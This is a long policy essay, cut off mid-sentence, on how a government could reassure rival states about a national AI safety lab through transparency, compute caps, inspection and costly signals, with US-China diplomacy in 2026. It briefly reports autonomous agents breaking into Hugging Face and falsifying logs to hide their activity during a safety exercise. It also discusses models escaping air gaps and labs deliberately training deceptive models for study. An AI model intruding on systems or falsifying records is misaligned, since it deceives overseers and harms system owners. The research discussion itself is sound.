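# Transparency and declared limits to reassure rivals about a national AI safety lab

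## Why a state AI safety lab could alarm a rival

A state AI safety lab is a government-run laboratory that trains its own frontier AI models to study and reduce their risks. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The idea appeals to people who think governments have too little first-hand knowledge of dangerous AI, but such a lab could alarm rival states, because training a frontier model for safety research takes much the same chips, staff and methods as training one for military or economic advantage. A rival watching from abroad has little evidence of which purpose the lab serves. A government that wants to do the research without alarming rivals has to find a way to show them what its lab is doing and on what scale.

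### What such a lab would do

The economist Samuel Hammond made a detailed early case for a state AI safety lab in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wanted the US government to bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into a joint venture under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. Ordinary commercial work would continue undisturbed. Companies developing models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept safety tests and outside audits. Hammond compared the riskiest research to gain-of-function experiments, which make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. He would allow such research only in secure, government-owned data centres with an "air gap" (no connection to outside networks), so that a model could not escape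 onto the internet.

Hammond wanted the government to go beyond supervision and pay for models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some it had reason to think dangerous. He saw no other way to learn what such models can do years before the market produces them. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at $200 million at most and thought that several billion dollars of public money would go well beyond it. Those are 2023 prices, and the same lead over industry would cost far more now. He also wanted researchers to deliberately provoke deceptive and power-seeking behaviour, and even to train AIs "to be bad", an idea he took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Planting a fault in a model lets researchers check whether their tests can find it.

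Part of the argument for a state lab is that a company has little commercial reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a less efficient model whose inner workings are easier to read. Hammond also thought deliberately bad models were too risky for a private body to make. The accidents of 2026 lend this some support. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, recalled in its report on the planned US-China incident hotline that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. But they did so during a safety exercise. Research into dangerous behaviour can itself cause an incident, so a foreign government has reason to worry about a safety lab even if it trusts the lab's intentions. Hammond conceded that his project might leap straight to a superintelligence, and preferred that this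 happen under controlled conditions if it was going to happen anywhere. That may not reassure a rival state, which would share the risk but have no say in the controls.

No state has publicly said that it runs a lab of this kind. The best-known national institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (founded by the British government in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of the Commerce Department, and given its present name in 2025), mainly test models that companies have trained. Their staff look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for ways around a model's safeguards. Testing takes far less computing power than training and doesn't give the government a new frontier model, so a rival has much less to fear from it. It also makes the institutes depend on others for access to models, as US limits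 on British access have shown.

Governments also pay to train AI models outside safety labs. Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open language model, in 2025, and the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, begun the same year, is meant to produce models for scientific discovery. A secret training programme is also possible, and a rival could not rule it out from the public record.

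### What a training run is

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training run is one continuous computation that produces or substantially changes them. The weights start out random. The computers take a batch of text, use the weights to predict each next token (a word or part of one), measure how wrong the predictions were, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a frontier model, they repeat this batch after batch for trillions of tokens, over weeks or months, on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program can mark, such as coding problems. This turns a general text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks by itself.

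The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For the first and normally largest stage of training there is a simple estimate:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. For illustration, training a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 20,000 chips can each do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice, the run lasts about 87 days.

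Nobody can tell a training run's purpose from this arithmetic. The same run, on the same text, can produce a model for research, a commercial product or a military tool. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help both the people defending a hospital's network and an intelligence service trying to break in. The differences between these uses come mostly from further training after the original run. That training can cost a small fraction as much, and anyone who holds the weights can copy them and do it. Safety research can also produce things with other uses. A lab that trains a model to deceive or hack, in order to study it, then has a model that others could use for those purposes. Even a method for making models follow instructions reliably, which looks like pure safety work, would be useful to an army.

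### The security dilemma

In 1950, John Herz used the term "security dilemma" for what follows when one state's precaution looks like a threat to another. State A arms itself because it is afraid. State B sees the arms but not the fear, so it arms too, which confirms A's fear. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and the means of attack look the same as the means of defence.

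For the reasons given above, a safety lab comes close to meeting the condition about looks. Whether attack has the advantage in AI is an open question, but leaders talk as if whoever gets there first wins everything. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that President Trump said on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. Chinese audiences hear a good deal of this talk. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported the US defence secretary's plan for an "AI-first" military alongside news of US-China talks on AI risk.

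Several features of Hammond's plan would look more threatening to Beijing than he intended. The air gap and top-secret sites, meant to keep a model from escaping, would also prevent outsiders from seeing what the lab was doing. The plan involves the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. One of the project's five functions was to train models for the government's own needs, on the same national network of data centres. Hammond also defended the name by pointing out that the original Manhattan Project had not tried to slow the building of atomic weapons, "but to master it".

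A modest state lab that stayed behind industry might give a rival little extra to fear, since American companies already train frontier models. This applies much less to Hammond's lab, which was meant to go well beyond what companies could afford, and whose results the government would hold directly without having to buy or commandeer them.

Arms control offers the first government two broad kinds of help, confidence-building measures and verification. A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, that gives other states information or predictability without itself reducing arms. One example is the Moscow-Washington hotline, which the two governments agreed to in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and opened that August. It removed no missiles and confirmed neither side's claims. Verification means that another party checks a state's declaration for correctness (whether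 what it declared is accurate) and completeness (whether it left anything out). Publishing a list of training runs is a confidence-building measure, and verification starts when an outsider can compare the list with the machines. Until then, the list reassures a rival only to the extent that publishing it would have hurt a state with hostile aims.

Four measures could help other countries understand what a safety lab is doing. The government could publicly declare a cap on the computing power its lab will use. It could also publish the question each training run is meant to answer. Foreign observers could watch the work inside the lab, under rules that protect sensitive material. Joint or allied hosting would put the lab, or the computers it depends on, under the control of more than one government.

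### Where US-China diplomacy stood in December 2026

So far the United States and China have agreed on confidence-building measures for AI but not on verification. The talks date back to the two presidents' 2023 meeting in San Francisco. According to 央视新闻 (CCTV News), officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two leaders affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, they agreed in Beijing to resume government talks on AI.

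In September, a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an incident alert system. Chip export controls were not discussed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the American one says "SI". Trump had lowered expectations beforehand, saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

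In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

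It is less clear how the channel will work, or whether it is running yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV around the start of October that he understood it was already running, but on 19 November Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that its details were still to be settled in the coming days. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution listed accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research among the possible triggers, so an accident at a safety lab could prompt an alert. But such an alert would come only after something had gone wrong, and the other side would learn nothing from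 it about the runs that go to plan.

The United States also tightened its chip controls in the week of the next summit. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule against the remote use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold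 at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At the efficiency assumed in the invented example above, 750 such chips would need more than six years to complete the run that took 20,000 chips 87 days.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Bessent's Treasury Department was thus leading the talks on shared risk while drafting the new limits on China's access to computing power. Each policy makes sense on its own, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to restrict others' computing power without discussing its own. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule.

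Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule was due to take effect. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent said on television that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military action autonomously. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that American labs had to keep their lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no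 details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Little had changed by early December. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States sought "strategic stability" with China but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and a fourth Trump-Xi meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

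None of the commitments announced up to then limits the computing power either state may use to train a model, obliges a government to announce its training runs, or gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described covers models being prepared for release, but a safety lab might never release the models it most needs to explain.

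## What makes a reassurance believable

A rival would learn almost nothing from a government's announcement that its lab exists only for safety research, because a government using the lab as a cover would announce the same thing. A reassurance is informative only if it would be much harder for a state with hostile aims to give than for a state without them. Scholars of international relations call such an action a costly signal. They disagree about which kinds of costly signal are convincing and how often the people receiving them notice.

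### Costly signals

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders make their words credible. They can sink costs by spending money in advance that they can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they fail to do what they said, usually because people at home would punish them. In Fearon's game model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also creates a greater risk of war.

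Fearon had in mind leaders who want to look ready to fight. Sunk costs are less useful to a government with a safety lab, which wants to look harmless. Spending a billion dollars on a reporting office and a visitor centre shows only that the government can afford it, because one hoping for a decisive military lead would spend as much to keep its rival calm. A believable reassurance has to be harder for a hostile state to give than for a harmless one, which usually means giving up something a hostile state badly wants, such as secrecy or the ability to carry out a very large training run.

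Tied hands look more promising. A legislature could pass a law that ends the lab's funding if any run exceeds a published limit. But the penalty works only if people at home notice the breach and object to it. Voters who have often heard that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything might forgive their government for breaking the limit to get there first.

Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of cost. A state pays instalment costs over time, such as a yearly budget for resident foreign inspectors. It pays reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them later, depending on what it does. A safety lab's reducible costs might include specialised equipment that is worth its price only if the lab goes on doing safety research. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but reducible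 costs could do so even when low.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) analyzes when costly signals can reassure a rival, with Gorbachev's Soviet Union as its main case. In this kind of theory, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state prefers exploitation. Either type can make a gesture that leaves it worse off if the other side takes advantage. Kydd's central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

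The gesture also has to be large enough to put off a deceiver but small enough for a sincere government to risk. Showing foreign visitors round an empty lecture hall is too small, because a deceiver could easily do the same. Handing a rival the weights of the lab's best model would be far more convincing, but even a sincere government would refuse, because the damage would be too great if it had misjudged the rival. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects.

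Reassurance is harder when attack and defence look alike, as Robert Jervis pointed out, and a safety lab has this problem. Where the two differ, a peaceful state can reassure its neighbours by building fortresses and not buying tanks. A safety lab's purchases look the same whatever the lab is for, so the government has to reassure rivals in some other way, such as limiting how much it buys or letting outsiders look inside the lab.

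### A worked example

Bayes's formula gives the amount by which a signal should change a rival's mind. Call the lab a "cover" if its real purpose is strategic advantage and "benign" if it is not:

P(cover | signal) = P(signal | cover) × P(cover) ÷ [P(signal | cover) × P(cover) + P(signal | benign) × P(benign)]

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the rival starts by giving 30% to the lab being a cover. It thinks that a benign state would publish the purposes of its training runs with probability 0.95 and a deceptive one with probability 0.90. If the government publishes, the rival's new estimate is

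(0.90 × 0.30) ÷ (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.27 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 29%

Publication has barely changed the rival's estimate of the probability that the government is deceptive, which is still about 30%. Suppose the rival then asks for intrusive inspection, and thinks a benign state would accept with probability 0.8 and a deceptive one with probability 0.2. If the government accepts, the estimate falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 10%.

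| Request to the government | Benign state agrees | Deceptive state agrees | Rival's estimate of a cover after agreement | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the purposes of runs | 0.95 | 0.90 | 29% | 46% |
| Accept intrusive inspection | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10% | 63% |

The last column shows why a government may want to publish even though publishing does so little to reassure rivals. Almost every state would publish in this example, so refusing looks bad.

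The 10% estimate reflects only the government's agreement to let inspectors in, before they have seen anything. If the inspectors would catch a cover half the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean report lowers the estimate to about 5%.

The result depends heavily on the rival's guess about what a deceiver would do. If the rival thinks a deceptive state would accept inspection with probability 0.7, confident that it could hide the evidence, acceptance lowers the rival's estimate of deception only from 30% to 27%. Acceptance is persuasive only if inspectors get enough access to deter a deceiver from agreeing. The same access could also deter a benign state, which is why one benign state in five refuses in the example.

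### Showing enough without showing too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory around this last difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They consider a host state that might arm in secret and a second state that might monitor it. For a deal to hold, monitoring must be good enough to deter the host from cheating, but it must not reveal so much about the host's weaknesses that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal.

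In slightly simplified notation, the host has no reason to cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and G is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than if the other side had caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the deterrent. S is the value the deal creates, which the other side can use to reward the host and can withdraw if it finds cheating. If the arming succeeds, the other side finds out, because new weapons are visible at once in the model. If it has not yet succeeded, monitors detect it with probability τ. The factor δ, a little below one, discounts the future.

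Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Each time the host tries, it has a 28% chance of losing the reward if the detection rate is 20%, and an 82% chance if the detection rate is 80%.

The temptation to cheat sets a minimum acceptable level of monitoring, and the host's security sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman's theory also implies that if inspection revealed nothing except whether the host was cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation. In their theory, mistrust alone does not prevent agreement, because the host can cure it by opening up, but agreement fails when opening up would itself endanger the host.

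Their leading case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept suspicion alive and contributed to the 2003 invasion. American officials had some reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work, including most of its biological weapons programme, until a family quarrel led Saddam's son-in-law to defect.

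Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers still agreed to limit their largest warships, a limit that spies could verify without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union also mostly chose limits that each could check by itself, and they agreed to inspections in the rare cases where both thought the risk was small.

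The trade-off is worse when the limited activity is small, quick or similar to ordinary civilian work, because inspectors then have to look more closely and in more places. It also depends on what else they might see. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worse at government sites, especially military bases and weapons factories, than at civilian firms in a country with a free press. By this reasoning, a government could later open a safety lab to inspectors much more easily if it had put the lab in its own civilian building rather than on the grounds of a nuclear weapons laboratory, even if the research were the same.

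### Dual-use technology

Nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, yet states have managed to limit some of it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why some technologies are easier to limit. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A state needs more information to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, and an inspector looking at one thing will probably learn about many others when integration is high.

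They coded 24 technologies in 29 episodes. States could reach agreements with little trouble over information when military use was easy to recognise and the technology had few uses, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s. When military use was hard to recognise and the technology had many uses, the researchers found what they call a "dead zone". It includes cyber weapons, drones and space technology after 1970. The only agreement in this zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious problems with verification.

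The US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons illustrate the dead zone. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans said it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration conceded that inspection might settle such questions in principle but concluded that it would reveal too much.

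Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But states accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in their civilian plants. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to low integration, meaning that a nuclear plant stands apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

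The military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for their space programme and their missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American analysts could tell the two apart from a distance, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

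Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military AI will probably look like civilian AI from outside, evidence of its use will be deep in its code, and governments will fear that any access reveals too much about their other forces and industries. They suggest that states may do better to agree on limits to behaviour, such as how they use AI, than on limits to what they possess, even though violations would then be detected only after the damage was done. This is a forecast about international controls on military AI. AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, and their selection rules excluded components such as microprocessors, so they did not test a limit on computing power. Their evidence gives good reason to doubt that a rival could verify a model's purpose by examining it, but it is much less relevant to whether the rival could check how much computing power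 the model used.

### Whether openness prevents sabotage or guides it

The worst outcome considered so far is continued suspicion of the lab, but a rival might also sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state which sees a rival reaching for a monopoly on advanced AI will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that this threat already restrains the great powers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The saboteur would begin with espionage. It might then bribe or blackmail insiders into tampering with training data, or quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, in the extreme case, bomb the building.

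*Superintelligence Strategy* warns against a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Satellites would easily find the compound, and a rival could strike it before the project finished its work. Samuel Hammond's proposed safety lab might look much the same to the Chinese government.

Hendrycks and colleagues think openness can lower the danger. Each side can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which help it tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones and leave the acceptable ones alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments. A safety lab that could prove its modest size would have a fair claim to be left alone.

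Their own account of sabotage also contains the main objection, which is that an attacker needs to know what to hit, and inspectors may find out. Vaynman and Volpe make the general point that information from an inspection can go straight into a rival's targeting plans or help it carry out sabotage in peacetime.

A state has much less to gain from admitting inspectors if it expects its rival to attack whatever they find. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also recognised that inspections would let Moscow see that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack. Soviet suspicion of a bomb was a large part of the danger to West Germany, so disproving it helped. Iraq, by contrast, concluded that inspection would help an enemy that wanted to bring down its government in any case.

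The risk of being transparent about a safety lab depends largely on which facts the government reveals. A rival with satellites probably already knows where a large data centre is, so publishing the address adds little risk. The layout of the cooling system, the software on the machines and the names of the engineers who can change the training code would be far more useful to a saboteur, and a copy of the weights would be useful to anyone. The scale and stated purposes of the lab's training runs would not help an attacker much, and they are what a worried rival most needs to know, which makes the trade-off between reassurance and security less severe.

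Even if the government chooses well which facts to disclose, openness protects the lab only if those facts are reassuring. A government that proved it was training the world's most powerful model would confirm its rival's fear. Proof of good intentions also does not make accidents less likely, and Hendrycks and colleagues count accidents as a threat to the rival's survival too.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the feared AI exists, based on a guess about how close it is. A wrong guess could start the conflict that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives saboteurs cover. This unpredictability could also cast suspicion on innocent inspectors, because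 the lab would have trouble ruling them out if a run failed soon after their visit.

### How people read signals

People's existing convictions affect how they interpret a signal, so they don't always respond as the ideal reader in Bayes's formula would. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals from Iran changed minds, but mostly among doves, who needed the least reassurance. Hawks, who were more suspicious to begin with, moved less, so the same signals widened the gap between the two groups.

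Some hawks may be reasoning consistently from different assumptions. The reader in the worked example who thought that most deceivers would accept inspection moved only to 27%, and the formula gives no grounds for calling that reader wrong. A government may therefore win over the people in a rival capital who already wanted to deal with it, without changing the minds of those who most favour a military response.

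*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, found a similar tendency to believe bad news more readily than good. People saw mobilising a small part of an army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. If officials think the same way, one unexplained training run could undo the reassurance built up by years of punctual reports.

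Evidence from politicians is valuable because they, unlike ordinary citizens, run foreign policy. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both changed how resolved the politicians judged another state to be, as they did with the public. This is encouraging for the theory, but the experiment tested signals of resolve rather than reassurance, and *Quick on the Draw* gives some reason to think a promise of restraint is harder to convey than a threat.

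*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions and how British officials judged those of Nazi Germany. The study supports her selective attention thesis, which holds that leaders and intelligence services look at different evidence, each choosing what fits its own expectations and needs. Yarhi-Milo found that policymakers sometimes ignored signals that required real sacrifice from the sender and gave more weight to vivid information that required less, often from personal meetings. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with her, leaders frequently set aside their own experts' assessments, while intelligence analysts concentrate on things like military capability.

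A government explaining its safety lab therefore has at least two audiences in the rival capital. Intelligence analysts would probably care most about the number of chips and the size of the training runs. Their leader may be more impressed by a visit or a conversation with the other president, though costly signaling theory implies that these should count for much less. None of these studies tested Chinese officials, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to them.

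### When the government changes

A sincere government cannot guarantee that its successor will keep its promises. The United States agreed to the Iran nuclear deal under one president and left it in 2018 under the next. A rival that trusts today's leaders still has to consider who will control the lab, its chips and its stored model weights in five years.

Doubt about what later governments will do can cancel most of what a good signal achieved. In the worked example, accepting inspection lowered the rival's estimate of the chance that the lab is a cover to about 10%. Suppose the rival also sees a 20% chance that a later government would turn a benign lab to hostile use. The chance that the lab is a threat now or will become one is then 0.097 + 0.903 × 0.20, or about 28%, which is close to where the rival started, even though nobody has lied and the inspectors may have done their work perfectly.

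Tied hands help somewhat, because a new government can drop a policy statement quickly but needs votes to repeal a law and has to give notice before it leaves most treaties. Inspection helps too. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host can break a deal openly by shutting the monitors out and then starting to arm, but the other side sees this and can respond at once. How much that warning is worth depends on the breakout time, meaning how long the state would then need to reach the feared capability. A lab with a few thousand chips might need years, while one that already had enough for the largest training runs could begin the same week.

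## Declared caps on computing power

A rival can judge a declared cap by how much it lengthens the lab's breakout time. Some limits that sound strict lengthen it only a little.

### What a cap can limit

The most familiar cap is a limit on the FLOP in any one training run. Regulators already use such thresholds. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 10²⁶ FLOP had become the standard point at which a model attracts extra scrutiny. A per-run limit does not restrict how many runs a lab makes or how many chips it owns. A lab could also split one large project into several runs, each starting from the previous run's weights, unless the rules count their combined FLOP.

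A limit on total FLOP per year stops the lab from getting around the rule by doing more runs. But the lab could spend the whole year's allowance on a single run, and it could own far more chips than it needs to use that allowance. A limit on the number of chips restricts both training and using models. Because one new chip may be as fast as several old ones, a limit on the chips' combined peak speed is safer than a limit on their number.

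The government could also limit the lab's electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts. A power limit is attractive because a large site's cooling equipment is visible from outside. But the same limit allows more computing with each generation of chips, because manufacturers keep making them more energy-efficient.

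The last option is to keep the lab's models a set distance behind the best commercial ones. This could be surprisingly reassuring. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a US lab stayed a full year behind the best American companies, its models would also be about five months behind China's best. But the promise is hard to define. Companies may have stronger models they have not released, and two models can rank differently on different tests. Belfield also points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so the lab could break its promise by accident. And a lab that stays a year behind could still own enough chips to catch up quickly.

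Researchers disagree widely about where to set a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which set a maximum size for training runs. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. All four would apply to every developer, which makes them much more ambitious than a cap on one government lab.

### Breakout time

The size of a run depends on the hardware and on how long it operates:

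total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the lab achieves in practice. If the lab has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and achieves 40% utilisation, it can do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so the lab could do about twelve such runs a year.

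As of September 2025, the largest run in the research group Epoch AI's published estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies may well have done larger runs since. The lab's 10,000 chips would need about four years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while 100,000 chips would need about 145 days.

A limit on the size of runs doesn't affect how quickly a lab could complete a larger run once the limit is dropped. Suppose two governments promise that their labs will never exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in a run, keep the promise for years, and then abandon it on the same day. A lab with 10,000 chips would need four years to complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, while a lab with 100,000 would need less than five months. A government can change a limit on runs with a memo, because it is only a rule about how the lab uses its machines. To get round a limit on hardware, the government would have to buy chips, find electricity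 for them and put up a building.

Four years is an overestimate, however, because a government in a hurry would add to the lab's 10,000 chips. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. If the smaller lab could add 90,000 chips in four months, it would finish the large run about nine months after the government dropped the cap. The hardware limit would then give a rival about four months more than it would have against the larger lab. That is much less than the simple sum suggests, but still more than a limit on runs would provide, and a rival might notice the construction.

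The government might not need to build anything if it could take over chips that companies already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which a lab with 10,000 would have about one in every two thousand. A cap therefore has to include any computing power the lab rents, borrows or requisitions. Even then, it restricts only the lab. An American president could order a company to do a huge training run whether or not a safety lab existed, so the lab's cap can't remove rivals' fear of this. It can show only that the government has not added a large new cluster of its own.

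The same problem affects much broader plans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide ban, led by the United States and China, on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They concede that if AI chips continue to exist, a country may be able to break out of the ban too quickly for others to stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, under close monitoring, so that people could continue using existing AI.

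Some proposals combine limits on training with limits on speed. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests, as an example, limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. Another proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has the same training limit but a speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which is the peak speed of the 10,000 chips in the example above. If that speed limit applied to a lab's whole cluster, the lab would need almost eight years to reach the training limit at 40% utilisation, so the speed limit would be the main constraint.

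A government could also restrict how it connects the chips. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights, which takes fast links. Answering users' questions takes much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside, which can carry text but can't support large-scale training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, calls for a "Compute Pause Button" to block runs above a critical size and also includes limits on connections among its measures. A lab with many chips for testing models could use this design to show that it had not prepared them for training, though it would have to do its own training on a separate, smaller cluster. How much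 breakout time this added would depend on how long the lab needed to rewire the testing chips.

### How a fixed cap loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate by Ho and others that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability fall to about a third each year. If that continues for two years, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁵ today. If the requirement falls by a factor of six each year instead, the same run will be worth 3.6 × 10²⁶, not far short of the largest run in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates. A limit on hardware suffers in the same way:

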